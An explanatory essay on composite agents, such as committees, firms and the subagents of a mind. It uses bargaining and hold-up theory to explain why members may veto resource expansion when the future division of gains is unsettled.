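# Unsettled division of future gains as an obstacle to unanimous expansion in composite agents

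## What is a composite agent, and why would its members agree to acquire resources?

A composite agent is an agent whose behaviour results from several members, each with its own goals. Law partnerships and federations of states are examples. Some researchers also describe a single mind as a set of goal-directed parts (often called subagents) that decide among themselves what the whole will do.

A composite agent sometimes has the chance to acquire resources, such as money, land or computing power. The expansion is the joint decision to acquire them, and the future division is who then gets to use them and for what. An expansion gives the members more to share, so it seems that every member should welcome it, but this is much less clear while the future division is unsettled.

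### Committees, coalitions and bargains

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent that prefers whichever pizza topping it already has, pepperoni or mushrooms, and will not swap it for the other. No utility function, meaning a numerical score that ranks every outcome, captures this behaviour, but a committee of two does. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, the other cares only about getting mushrooms, and the committee changes the order only if neither objects. It will therefore add either topping to a pizza that lacks it, but will never trade one topping for the other.

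Under the unanimity rule, a composite agent acts only if no member objects. Members of Wentworth's committee object exactly when a change would lower their utility. Apart from changes that matter to nobody, the committee therefore passes only Pareto improvements, which make at least one member better off and none worse off. Wentworth claims that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. He leaves out uncertainty, though, and calls extending the model to cover it a wide-open problem. This gap matters for expansion because it is usually uncertain what a member will get from resources that nobody holds yet.

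It isn't obvious that a mind works by unanimity, either. In the comments on the essay, one reader suggested that a majority or plurality of parts would decide. Another replied that some parts are strong enough to block a given decision, and that an observer who looks only at those parts will see something like a committee with vetoes. On this weaker reading of unanimity, an expansion needs the consent only of members who could stop it, and a weak member's objection may not matter.

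To describe how the goals of AI systems might develop, Richard Ngo (2024) proposes in *Coalitional agency* to treat each goal as a subagent that understands its situation, protects its own interests and bargains with the others. A subagent that forms early can secure influence and keep it after more intelligent ones appear, much as childhood goals still shape an adult's behavior. In Ngo's 2025 version of the theory, subagents bargain mainly over decision procedures, because they cannot list in advance every choice the whole agent will face. Ngo describes the theory as speculative.

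Members of such a group can all benefit from belonging to it, but they need not. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) shows this more formally. It represents each member as a probability distribution that puts high probability on the outcomes the member favours. A member's welfare is the average logarithm of the probabilities it gave to whatever happens. With only two possible outcomes, A and B, two members with different distributions cannot both gain from a merger. The merged probability of A lies between their own. For the member that gave A the higher probability, the merger makes A less likely, which helps only if that member favours B. For the other member, it makes A more likely, which helps only if that member favours A. These conditions cannot both hold, because a member that favours B gives A a lower probability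 than a member that favours A does.

With three or more outcomes, some groups can merge so that every member gains, provided that the merger multiplies the members' probabilities together, each raised to a weight. If the merger takes a weighted average instead, no group can. As Lee and colleagues point out, averaging amounts to picking one member at random and letting it decide for the group. Whether everyone gains therefore depends on the rule that combines the members as well as on what they want. The model contains no resources or growth, so this result is useful for understanding expansion only by analogy.

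Members who bargain compare each offer with their fallback, which is what they get if bargaining fails. (Economists also call it the disagreement point.) In the pizza committee the fallback is the pizza already on the table. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing among the many agreements that beat everyone's fallback. For two members with utilities u₁ and u₂ and fallbacks d₁ and d₂, the Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of their gains:

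(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Suppose the two members divide ten units, each unit adds one to the utility of whoever gets it, and their fallbacks are 0 and 4. If the first member gets x, the product of their gains over their fallbacks is x × (6 − x), which is largest at x = 3. The first member then gets 3 and the second gets 7, so each receives its fallback plus half of the remaining six units. Doubling the scale of one member's utility, including its fallback, doubles the product for every possible division and leaves the choice unchanged, so nobody has to compare one member's satisfaction with another's.

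Scott Garrabrant's work on what he calls geometric rationality builds on such products. *The geometric expectation* (Garrabrant, 2022) treats Nash bargaining as one case of maximising a weighted geometric mean, which raises each member's utility to the power of that member's weight and multiplies the results. *Respecting your local preferences* applies the rule inside one person. Two-thirds of the person wants to save the world and one-third wants to play video games, and the two parts get two-thirds and one-third of the time.

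### The argument for unanimous expansion

The simple argument that every member will agree to an expansion runs as follows.

1. Resources such as money and energy serve a very wide range of goals, so every member could use more of them.
2. A larger stock permits everything that the smaller stock permitted, since the composite agent can always leave the surplus idle.
3. For each member, then, the best use of the larger stock is at least as good as the best use of the smaller one.
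4. A member objects only to changes that make it worse off.
5. No member objects, and the composite agent expands.

Much of this comes from instrumental convergence, the thesis that some goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, help an agent achieve almost any final goal. Tarsney (2025) gives the most careful statement of it for present purposes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. His agent moves through a decision tree, and at each point it can reach a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. One position gives the agent at least as much power as another if every lottery reachable from the second is also reachable from the first. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals should then expect it to be at least as likely to choose the first position as the second, and strictly more likely if any additional lottery is reachable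 from the first.

The result becomes stronger if the new lotteries extend the old set in every direction. The agent will then almost certainly choose the larger set, and will give something up or run some risk to get it. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power have this effect, though he grants that it is quite an idealisation to say they help with any end whatever. He also grants that most real choices remove some options while adding others.

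He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict, for every pair, which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. For example, one position might let an agent remove one outcome from a lottery in which all outcomes are equally likely, while another lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent content with nearly everything would prefer the first position, so it could rule out the one outcome it dreads, while an agent that dislikes nearly everything would prefer the second, so it could raise the chance of the one outcome it wants. A composite agent could contain both, and its members would then disagree about which resources to pursue even before considering how to divide the gains.

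### The missing premise

Even if every member wants the same resources, the argument has a gap. A larger stock permits the whole to do more, but a member cares about what the whole will actually do for it. This difference doesn't matter in Tarsney's model, because the agent that acquires the options also chooses among them later, and he assumes the agent is certain that its goals will not change and that it will keep choosing by them. A member of a composite agent has no such assurance, because someone else may make the choice, or a bargain may determine it.

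Let S be the set of things that the composite agent can do now and S′ the larger set that it can do after the expansion. For a member with utility u, the best item in S′ is at least as good as the best item in S, because S′ contains S. But the member receives whatever the composite agent carries out, d(S) before the expansion and d(S′) after it, rather than the best item in the set. The argument therefore needs a separate premise that u(d(S′)) is at least as large as u(d(S)) for every member with a veto, and this premise is about the future division.

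Unanimous agreement to expand can easily fail. Suppose two members hold ten units and use five each, and an expansion would bring the stock to sixteen. If they later split it evenly, each gains three units. If they split it twelve and four, one of them ends up with one unit less than before. A member that foresees getting only four units will veto the expansion, even though sixteen units are enough to make both members better off.

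Tarsney comes close to the point when he asks whether power is rivalrous. He imagines friends ordering a pizza together who are so deferential that each would accept any topping another proposed. Each of them then has complete power over the pizza. Once the friends want different toppings and will not defer, one has the power to get his topping only if the others lack the power to prevent it. Members of a veto committee can always block one another's changes, so it would be odd to assume that when the committee can do more, each member can too.

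For some groups, the premise that members would agree to acquire resources needs little argument. A 2025 essay, *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, describes a restaurant kitchen in which clean plates, counter space and money help with nearly every dish. These are equally useful to every chef, but one who cares only about his own cake has reason to grab them at the start, while one who bakes the cake for the sake of the restaurant has reason to keep them within reach of the other chefs, and even to clear more counter space for them. A reader objected below the essay that the considerate chefs are all working towards the same overall ends. A reply suggested that roughly the same constraints on getting in others' way may apply to many different goals, so that an agent could respect them whatever it finally wants. That may be so, but the reply presents the idea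 as a mental picture that still needs a formal treatment, and the members of a composite agent have different ends by definition.

The premise is also present, rather quietly, in *Why Subagents?*. Wentworth's main example of a composite agent is a financial market, whose members are the traders. How wealth is distributed among them is a hidden variable: two markets can show the same prices and still go on to hold different portfolios, because different traders have grown rich. The traders never redistribute wealth for its own sake, as somebody would lose by it. Wentworth nevertheless lets the market accept an outside trade whenever some rearrangement of holdings among the traders would leave none of them worse off. Applied to expansion, this test is very easy to pass, since some harmless division of a larger stock nearly always exists. But the test makes sense only if the traders carry out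 the rearrangement together with the trade. If the division comes later, members have to vote on the acquisition alone. (Wentworth has since argued that members of such committees would contract their disagreements away.)

A simple example introduces the vocabulary economists use for bargains settled late. Two friends open a bakery before they have agreed on shares. *Ex ante* means before the venture, when both still have their old jobs and either can walk away. *Ex post* means afterwards, when the shop has customers and profits to divide. One friend has spent her savings on fitting out the premises, and that money is a sunk cost, which she cannot recover whatever happens. Now suppose the friends had signed a page promising each of them a fair share of what the shop earns. This is an incomplete contract, an agreement that leaves some later situations unregulated or regulates them in terms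 no enforcer can check. The page does not cover an offer from a supermarket chain to buy the bakery's name, and no court could establish what the friends meant by "fair".

The two standpoints can also lead to different verdicts within one person. Garrabrant extends his example in *Respecting your local preferences* to someone who does not yet know which of five kinds of world he is in. An hour spent on saving the world achieves five times as much in the fifth kind as in the first, with the others evenly spaced between. *Ex ante*, the part of him that wants to play games and the part that wants to save the world agree to spend all his time on games in the two worlds where effort achieves least, and all of it on world-saving in the other three. If the five are equally likely, both parts gain, because games get 40 per cent of the time on average instead of a third, and world-saving achieves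 80 per cent of what full-time effort would achieve, up from two-thirds. *Ex post*, the part that wanted to play gets nothing in three worlds out of five. Garrabrant regards that bargain as a mistake, because a wish to play games is about this world and is not satisfied by games played in another. He therefore counts the player in each world as a separate member with its own small weight, and the new bargain leaves a fifth of the time for games even in the world where effort achieves most.

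## When does expecting a poor share give a member a reason to refuse?

A member that expects only a small share of the new resources may still end up with more than it has now. Whether it has a reason to refuse depends on what it must give up for the expansion and whether it keeps its present holdings afterwards.

### The acceptance condition

A member agrees to an expansion if its expected holdings afterwards, minus its contribution, are at least its present holdings. Write H for its present holdings, c for its contribution and E[H′] for its expected holdings after the division, which is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is. The condition is then

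E[H′] − c ≥ H

Buchanan and Tullock (1962) use much the same test in *The Costs of Decision-Making* when they assume that everyone who joins an agreement expects to be no worse off for it. Averaging a member's possible outcomes extends the veto test from *Why Subagents?* to uncertain shares, at least if the member is risk-neutral, meaning that it values a gamble at its average outcome.

A member's later holdings have two parts: K, what it keeps of its present holdings, and G, what it gets of the new units. Rearranging the condition gives

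E[G] ≥ c + (H − E[K])

The new units must make up for a member's contribution and any expected loss of its present holdings. If the member contributes nothing and keeps everything it has, that total is zero and any share is enough.

Expecting a poor share is not by itself a reason to refuse an expansion. In an invented example, members A and B each hold 5 units, and an expansion would add 10. Suppose first that the expansion requires nothing from either member and that their present holdings are safe. A is a weak bargainer and expects only 1 of the 10 new units, so it would end with 6 units and B with 14. A would still have one more unit than if it refused.

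A similar situation is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Osborne's microeconomic theory lectures, *ECO2030* (2018), give the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better at any stage by acting differently. The responder accepts every offer, and the proposer, who foresees this, keeps the whole sum. A is in the responder's position if it votes once on a division that it cannot change.

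### Contributions that a poor share does not repay

Now suppose that the expansion yields 10 new units, but each member must contribute 4 units before they divide them. Present holdings are otherwise safe, and A expects 30 per cent of the new units. A would contribute 4 units and receive 3, a net loss of 1, while B would contribute 4 and receive 7, a net gain of 3. A therefore refuses, and the pair forgoes a joint gain of 2 units.

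Each member needs 40 per cent of the new units to break even, so both would accept any division that gives A between 40 and 60 per cent. The trouble is that A pays first. Once it has paid, the 4 units are a sunk cost, and it will take 3 new units rather than none. B therefore has no need to offer A enough to cover its costs, and a member that foresees this bargain will not pay in the first place. (This is the starting point of the economic theory of hold-up.)

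A member may also have to contribute before it knows what the new resources are worth to it. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991), a paper on why governments reject trade reforms that would raise total income, models workers with this problem. After a reform, a worker can move to a better-paid industry, but she must pay a fixed sum before she learns how much the move itself would cost her. Suppose the other industry pays 4 more and moving will cost her either 2 or 6, with equal probability. She moves and gains 2 if the cost is 2, and she stays and gains nothing if it is 6, so the chance to move is worth 1 on average. She will not pay more than 1 for it, even though she might turn out to gain 2. In the same way, a member might refuse to contribute to an expansion that would have repaid its contribution.

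### Present holdings that the later bargain reopens

Even a member that contributes nothing to the expansion can lose if the later bargain covers old units as well as new ones. Two university departments might keep separate budgets for years, until a large grant arrives and the dean redivides both budgets. In the 20-unit example, the members would divide all 20 units afresh. A needs at least 5 to be no worse off, so it refuses if its bargaining power, the share of the stock it can obtain, is below 5/20, or 25 per cent.

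With bargaining power of 20 per cent, A would get 4 units and B would get 16, leaving A with less than the 5 it already had. If the members had bargained over only the new units, A would have got 2 of them and kept its original 5, for a total of 7. A's weak bargaining power therefore gives it a good reason to refuse only if the old units are also open to bargaining.

The Nash bargaining solution never gives a member less than its fallback, so A could get less than 5 units only if it could no longer walk away with 5. Suppose that, once the composite agent has the new resources, A would get nothing if bargaining failed, while B would get 12 units, perhaps because the expansion strengthened B. Splitting the remaining 8 units evenly would then leave A with 4.

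How safe a member's present holdings are depends partly on what agreements can cover. In Rajan and Zingales's *The Tyranny of Inequality* (1995), two parties deal repeatedly but cannot contract over every aspect of their relationship, so what each owns within it depends on how the relationship develops. They may then pass up mutually beneficial projects, even ones they could easily have contracted for. Rajan and Zingales find the problem most severe when one party has relatively poor opportunities to produce anything, and suggest this may explain why inefficient parties have so much influence.

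It might seem that a fair rule for dividing the whole stock would protect everyone, but this is not so in general. Moulin and Thomson (1988), in *Can everyone benefit from growth?*, show that no rule for dividing a stock of varying size can meet all three of these requirements:

- No other division would make someone better off without making anyone worse off.
- Nobody loses when the stock grows.
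- Everyone does at least as well as with an equal share of everything.

An equal split meets all three when there is only one kind of resource, as in the example of A and B. The conflict arises when members need different mixtures of several resources. Suppose a modeller and an archivist share a server with 12 units of memory and 12 of processing. Each of the modeller's tasks takes 1 unit of memory and 2 of processing, while each of the archivist's takes 2 of memory and 1 of processing. They can run four tasks each, which uses all the memory and processing.

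Now the server gains 12 more units of processing power. With half of everything, the modeller could run six tasks and the archivist three, and together these tasks would use up the memory. A rule that guarantees everyone at least the value of an equal share must therefore give them exactly six and three. If the server had gained 12 units of memory instead, the same reasoning would give the modeller three tasks and the archivist six. For neither to lose in either case, the rule must give each of them at most three tasks at the start. But the server could then run four for each, so no rule can meet all three requirements even here.

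The Nash bargaining solution has the same difficulty if both fallbacks are zero. It gives each user four tasks before the extra processing power arrives, and six to the modeller and three to the archivist afterwards, so the archivist would have good reason to vote against the upgrade. Guaranteeing the archivist four tasks would remove that reason, but it would also make the upgrade useless, because the server would not have enough memory left for the modeller to run more than four.

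### Refusing a gain in the hope of a larger one

A member may also refuse an expansion that would leave it better off. Suppose again that the expansion is free and present holdings are safe, and that B offers A 2 of the new units. Agreeing would take A from 5 units to 7. But B gets none of the new units without A's consent, so A might veto the expansion, hoping that B will then offer 5. If A thinks a veto will bring it 5 new units with probability q and otherwise end the project, refusing gains it 5q units on average, while agreeing gains it 2 for certain. Refusing is therefore better only if q is above 40 per cent. If B's offer is final, q is zero and A forgoes 2 units by refusing.

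A's refusal can change the offer if B is unsure what A would settle for. *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) traces research on this to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1960 described bargaining as a struggle to establish commitments to favourable positions. Some later models let bargainers commit openly. In others, one side does not know whether the other will ever give way, so a refusal by A can make B more inclined to believe that A never will.

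Buchanan and Tullock use this sort of manoeuvring to explain why agreement can take so much effort even when everyone gains from it. Each party hides how much it wants the agreement and tries to keep the others' gains small. This may benefit each party individually, but the effort is wasted for the group because it only changes how a fixed gain is divided. Agreement is harder in larger groups. In a group of two, a member that holds out knows that it will forfeit its own gain if the other does not give in. In a group of three, the whole gain still depends on each member's consent, but each bears less of the responsibility for a failure, so Buchanan and Tullock expect each to be more reluctant to make concessions.

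They also find that a person gains much less by holding out when someone else's consent would do instead. In some towns, an exception to the zoning rules goes through unless 20 per cent of the neighbouring property owners protest. An owner who turns down compensation may then find that too few others will join the protest. If every owner had to consent, the most stubborn could hold out for the whole surplus. The unanimity rule gives every member of a composite agent this power. A majority rule would take it away, but the others could then outvote a member that stood to lose its contribution or its present holdings.

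Buchanan and Tullock also describe trading in small steps as a remedy, since there is less to fight over in each step. In the example, this would mean ten expansions of one unit each. A could then gain little by blocking any one of them, but it could still threaten to block them all.

Buchanan and Tullock are fairly confident that rational parties will eventually reach an efficient agreement, because the gains remain available until they do. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020) assumes instead that a tougher stance always brings some risk that bargaining will break down. Buchanan and Tullock's view seems right for an opportunity that will still be there next year. But if A and B are bidding for land at an auction and A vetoes the bid only to get better terms, they could easily lose the land.

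Strategic refusal also requires more understanding than the other kinds, because a member has to predict how the others will respond to its veto as well as what it will receive. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo finds this awareness plausible for high-level subagents, such as those corresponding to broad worldviews, and less so for lower-level ones. The committee members in *Why Subagents?* never refuse strategically, since they veto only changes that would make them worse off.

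### Telling the reasons apart

Seeing which guarantee would change a member's vote can show why it refuses. A floor under present holdings excludes those holdings from the later bargain. Reimbursement returns members' contributions out of the new units before the members divide the rest. The table below shows A's total after the expansion, minus what A contributed, in each of the three cases. A agrees only if this figure is at least 5.

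| Why A refuses | No guarantee | With a floor | With reimbursement |
|---|---|---|---|
| It must pay 4 and expects 30% of the new units | 4 | 4 | 5.6 |
| The bargain covers all 20 units and A expects 20% | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| B offers 2 new units and A wants more | 7 | 7 | 7 |

In the first row, reimbursement returns 4 units to each member and leaves 2 to divide. A gets 0.6 units and B gets 1.4, so both gain. A floor doesn't help here, because the units A had left after paying were never at risk. In the second row, no contribution needs repaying, so only the floor helps. In the third row, A already has everything that either guarantee would give it.

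A member may need both guarantees, the floor and the reimbursement, before it will agree. Suppose that A and one other member each pay 4 of their 5 units, and that the later bargain covers the 2 units they have left between them as well as the 10 new ones. With 20 per cent of the bargaining power, A would end with 2.4 units. A floor alone would raise this to 3 and reimbursement alone would raise it to 4.8, both still less than the 5 units A started with. With both guarantees, A would get 5.4 and agree.

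A member's stated reason for a veto is weak evidence of its motive, because a member holding out for more has an incentive to claim that it fears a loss. Offering the member a guarantee against loss is a better test, as long as it believes the others will honour the guarantee. If it accepts, the fear was probably real, and if it still refuses, it may want better terms. A member may also object because another member's gains would harm its own goal, however good its own terms are.

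### When the share is uncertain

Uncertainty about its share makes no difference to a risk-neutral member if the average share stays the same, but it can still change how a group votes. In an example from Fernandez and Rodrik, here scaled to 100 people, 40 work in an industry where everyone is certain to gain 0.2 from a reform. Of the other 60, 20 will also gain 0.2 and 40 will lose 0.2, but nobody can tell in advance which of them will gain. Each of the 60 therefore expects to lose about 0.07. Those 60 are a majority and vote against the reform, even though it would raise the total and 60 of the 100 people would gain from it.

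Fernandez and Rodrik think this may explain a pattern in the trade reforms of Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey. Authoritarian governments imposed those reforms against the wishes of business, which later became the reforms' staunchest defender. The pattern fits their model, but it is also consistent with firms simply disliking risk.

Uncertainty can also help a reform pass. In another of their examples, again scaled to 100 people, 10 are sure to gain 0.3. The other 90 don't know which 20 of them will gain 0.3 and which 70 will lose about 0.07, so each expects a small gain. Everyone therefore supports the reform beforehand, but 70 people regret it afterwards. Under majority rule those 70 can repeal it, whereas voters who reject a good reform never find out who would have gained, so Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that uncertainty tends to favour the status quo.

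This conclusion doesn't carry over directly to the unanimity rule. In the first example, telling people in advance who would lose would not save the reform, because the 40 losers would veto it. In the second, the reform could pass unanimously only while people did not know who would lose, and once it passed, the winners could veto its repeal. A and B's agreement can also depend on not knowing who will lose. Suppose they will divide all 20 units by a coin toss, with 16 for the winner and 4 for the loser. Each expects 10 on average and agrees, but if they knew the result in advance, the loser would refuse.

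A risk-averse member values a gamble at less than its average outcome, so it needs a higher average to agree. Suppose that A's satisfaction is the square root of its holdings, and that it expects to get either 1 or 11 of the 20 units, with equal probability. The average is 6, so a risk-neutral A would agree. But the average satisfaction is (√1 + √11)/2, or about 2.16, which is less than the √5, or about 2.24, that A gets from the 5 units it has now. A refuses because the gamble is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 4.7 units or so. It would accept a guaranteed 6 units, so the members could win its consent by settling its share in advance, without raising the average.

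Risk aversion makes no difference if A contributes nothing and its present holdings are safe. A's worst outcome is then keeping the 5 units it already has, so it loses nothing by agreeing.

Caution may also affect how large a share a member can expect. In Rasmusen's model, the more risk-averse of two bargainers gets the smaller share. A cautious member would then have reason to refuse both because its average share is lower and because it dislikes the risk around that share more. But this depends on how the bargaining works. Osborne models bargaining as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in, and finds that one side's greater risk aversion can leave its opponent worse off. In his model, a bargainer may even want to appear more risk-averse than he is.

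## How does hold-up work, and does it carry over to the parts of one agent?

In the earlier example, A refused to contribute 4 units to an expansion because it expected to get only 3 back once its contribution was sunk. Using a partner's sunk contribution to get better terms from that partner is called hold-up. The theory grew out of Ronald Coase's 1937 question of why some production takes place inside firms and some through contracts between them. Economists came to see a merger as one protection against hold-up. This makes it doubtful whether the idea applies to a composite agent, whose members already belong to one body.

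### How a partner becomes hard to replace

Klein, Crawford and Alchian's *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978) illustrates the problem with a printing press. Its owner installs it for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs $4,000 a day to finance and $1,500 to run, so the owner just breaks even. The only other publisher nearby would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and cut his payment to a little over $3,500. The owner will still do best to accept, and could lose almost $2,000 a day. Without the second publisher he could lose almost $3,000, because his only alternative would be to move the press, which would earn him $1,000 a day net.

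The press is a relationship-specific investment, worth more with a particular partner than with anyone else. Klein and colleagues' contribution was to measure the danger of hold-up by the gap between those two values, which can be large even in a market that anyone is free to enter. The newspaper can also be held up, because it can't wait for its printing and the press owner could allege breakdowns and ask for more money. They suggest that this may be why newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can use a distant printer, generally do not. They expect parties who foresee hold-up to make less specific investments and to pay for standby facilities they would otherwise do without.

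*The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) explains how a party with many possible partners ends up with one. Several suppliers may bid for a contract, but the winner then buys special equipment, trains its staff and learns on the job. Neither side can then cheaply replace the other, a change Williamson calls the fundamental transformation. It can also happen without special equipment, because two firms that work together develop a shared shorthand that is of little use with anyone else. Whenever circumstances change, they can haggle over who gets the gain from adapting, and they leave some improvements unmentioned because the haggling would use up the gain. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) explains that simple market contracts usually work well when the assets are generic, meaning equally useful to other partners.

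### Why the usual result is a smaller contribution

A small calculation shows how much investment hold-up can prevent. Suppose that an investment of i units creates a value of 8√i, and that the investor pays the whole cost but later receives only a share s of the value. Its net gain is

8s√i − i

An extra unit of investment costs 1 and brings the investor about 4s/√i, so the investor keeps investing until that return falls to 1, at i = 16s². The table shows the result for three shares. The joint surplus is the value created minus the cost of the investment.

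| Investor's share | Investment | Value created | Investor's net gain | Partner's gain | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

With an even split, the investor puts in a quarter of what would be best for the pair, and the pair loses 4 units of surplus. The investor still invests something, because its net gain is 16s², which is positive for any share s above zero. The first small amounts are so productive that even a small share of the return exceeds the investment. The classic result of hold-up is therefore too little investment. Members of a composite agent in this position would all vote for the expansion and then put too little into it.

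More bargaining power can also leave the partner worse off. It gets 6 units if it can claim three-quarters of the value, but 8 if it can claim only half, because the investor then contributes more.

Settling the share early doesn't solve this by itself, because the investor would still have put in only 4 units if the two had agreed beforehand on an even split. An early agreement helps if it can cover the investment as well as the split. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, notes that a contract could require the investment in return for an upfront payment, which would compensate the investor for the later hold-up. The problem arises only for investments that the parties cannot specify in a contract, such as the effort of coming up with ideas.

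The calculation also assumes that the investment is worthless outside the partnership. Suppose instead that the investor alone could get 4√i from it, half its value within the partnership, while the partner alone would get nothing. If they split the gain from staying together evenly, the investor receives 4√i plus half of the remaining 4√i, which is three-quarters of the whole. The investor then invests 9 units, and the joint surplus is 15.

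In *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, Moore describes this as a second incentive to invest, which partly offsets what the investor expects to lose in the bargain. He also cites a finding by de Meza and Lockwood that a different bargaining process can radically change the theory's predictions. For example, an outside offer might count only if it exceeds half the total value. The investor's 4√i doesn't, so the investor would go back to investing 4 units.

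Hold-up can lead an investor to refuse outright when the contribution is all-or-nothing. Suppose the investor must put in either 16 units or none, and expects 40 per cent of the value. It would get back only 12.8 units, so it refuses, and the pair loses the whole surplus of 16. If it could choose the amount, it would invest 2.56 units, for a joint surplus of 10.24. A's choice between paying 4 units and paying nothing was also all-or-nothing. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, observed the same refusal in language models acting as sellers. None of them would pay 8 to raise a product's value from 10 to 22 when the buyer could name the price afterwards.

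### Who decides where the contract is silent

Klein and colleagues expect firms to merge when contracts against hold-up become too costly. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, objected that an owner who sells his firm and becomes an employee is as self-interested as before, so it is unclear why a merger should make him behave better. They answered that a merger changes who makes the decisions the contract leaves open. They call the right to make these decisions about an asset a residual control right, and they treat owning the asset as holding that right. If a publisher's contract covers one print run and the book then sells unexpectedly well, the owner of the press decides whether to print more.

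In their model, the parties can bargain again at no cost once they know what the contract left out. They will therefore agree to a profitable second print run whoever owns the press. But a printer who owns the press can refuse the run, and so gets more of the profit than one who doesn't. Residual control therefore affects how the profit is divided, which in turn affects how much each party will invest beforehand. Giving one party control of an asset strengthens that party's incentive to invest and weakens the other's.

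Hart illustrates both effects with an owner who is considering building a power plant next to a coal mine. A contract can fix the quantity and price of coal for many years, but it cannot list every impurity that might matter. If ash becomes a problem, the mine's owner can demand a high price for cleaner coal. A plant owner who foresees this might build midway between several mines, even though transport would then cost more. If he buys the mine first, he can order the cleaner coal and has less to fear from building next door. But the mine's manager then needs his permission to try a better way of running the mine, and he can use his veto to take part of the gain, so she has less reason to look for improvements.

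The simple argument for unanimous expansion assumed that a larger set of possible actions could do no harm. Grossman and Hart reject a similar argument about mergers, that a merged firm can always do at least as well as two separate ones because the owner could leave the new subsidiary alone except where intervening helps. They reply that he cannot commit himself to this, since residual rights concern exactly the decisions that nobody could specify in advance. His freedom to intervene later discourages investment now, so the merged firm may do worse.

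Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, extended the theory to any number of owners and workers. They also defined residual control solely as the power to exclude others from an asset. In their example, a chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that will be worth 240 to a tycoon, but only if served aboard a particular yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need the consent of the skipper and the tycoon. An even three-way split would give him 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, he and the chef can replace the skipper. The chef then gets half, or 120, so he learns the cuisine.

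The chef would also learn it if he owned the yacht. But suppose the skipper can study the history of the local islands, at a cost of 100, and add another 240 to the value. If the chef owned the yacht, the skipper would face the three-way split and would not study the history. Both invest only if the tycoon owns the yacht, even though he invests nothing himself. For a similar reason, Hart and Moore argue that the galley and the hull should not have separate owners, because anyone who needed the whole yacht would have to bargain with both.

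The unanimity rule creates this difficulty for a composite agent if it also governs how members use the new resources. Every member can then block every use, much as if each owned an indispensable piece of the yacht. If the n members split the value of each contribution evenly, each keeps only 1/n of the value it adds. With four members and the numbers in the table, each would invest 1 unit instead of 16. So the veto that protects members when they vote on an expansion can also give them a reason to contribute little to it.

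### What carries over to members of one agent

Belonging to one body does not rule out hold-up. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that similar problems persist inside firms, and Hart points out that an irreplaceable mine manager would keep her hold-up power as an employee. A common purpose does not prevent conflict either. Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, show mathematically that, under natural physiological limitations, the best decision-making system for a single purpose can include "selfish" agents in conflict with one another. This result makes it more plausible that a brain could contain members with opposing goals. But conflict is not enough for hold-up, which also requires that a member has made a contribution the others could exploit.

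Hold-up requires a contribution that a member cannot take back. Members of organisations often make one, as when a law partner works long hours to build up a new office. In a single mind, the clearest example is perhaps a part giving up its current project. Suppose someone wants to compose music and also to sail round the world, and is considering five years of well-paid work. He can't sail without the money, so the part that wants to sail gives up little. The part that wants to compose gives up five years of composing, which no later use of the money will bring back.

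A member could also sink its effort in becoming useful to the others, as in Williamson's examples of learning on the job. The would-be composer might spend the five years writing advertising jingles and become good at work that pays for the boat but does little for his symphonies. Influence is a less clear case. A member that uses up its influence to win approval for the expansion has sunk it, but one that hands influence to another member has also changed the balance of power between them. That change can hurt the member that gave up influence even without hold-up.

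Hold-up in the strict sense also requires that a member's contribution could have been put to better use. If the member's time or computing power would otherwise have been idle, it gives up nothing by contributing them, and this kind of hold-up does not arise. The better use can be inside the composite agent. The part that wants to compose cannot leave for another mind, but before the job began it had the option to keep composing in this one.

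A member's exposure to hold-up also depends on whether it has an outside option after it has contributed. A law partner may be able to leave and take some clients with her, which limits what the other partners can demand. A part of a mind usually has no such exit, so it is more exposed, like the press owner without a second publisher. The part's only protection is whatever the mind does when its parts fail to agree. The part of the would-be composer that wants to compose has a reasonable fallback if he would then divide his time and money evenly by habit, but almost none if he would drift into spending everything on the boat.

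Hold-up also requires that the member can choose whether to contribute. In the economic models, nobody else can make a party's investment for it, and Moore stresses that a person's skills remain his own whoever employs him. A part of a mind may not have this control. Once the would-be composer takes the job, his composing time is gone, whatever the part that wants to compose does next. If that part has no veto and cannot withhold its contribution, its fear of a poor share has no effect on the decision. If it has a veto but cannot otherwise withhold its contribution, all it can contribute is a vote for the whole plan, and hold-up leads it to refuse.

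A part that can hold back effort but cannot block the plan would behave more like the investor in the table. Someone who takes a job and then does it half-heartedly might be an example, though tiredness could also explain his behavior. The theory doesn't apply to the pizza committee from the start of this discussion, because its members only vote and adding a topping requires no contribution from them.

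Hold-up also requires that someone can use the sunk contribution to demand better terms. Suppose a fixed rule gave a tenth of the money to the part that wants to compose. That part might well refuse to give up five years for that share, because the deal would be bad. But this would not be hold-up, because nobody could change the terms after it had given up the years.

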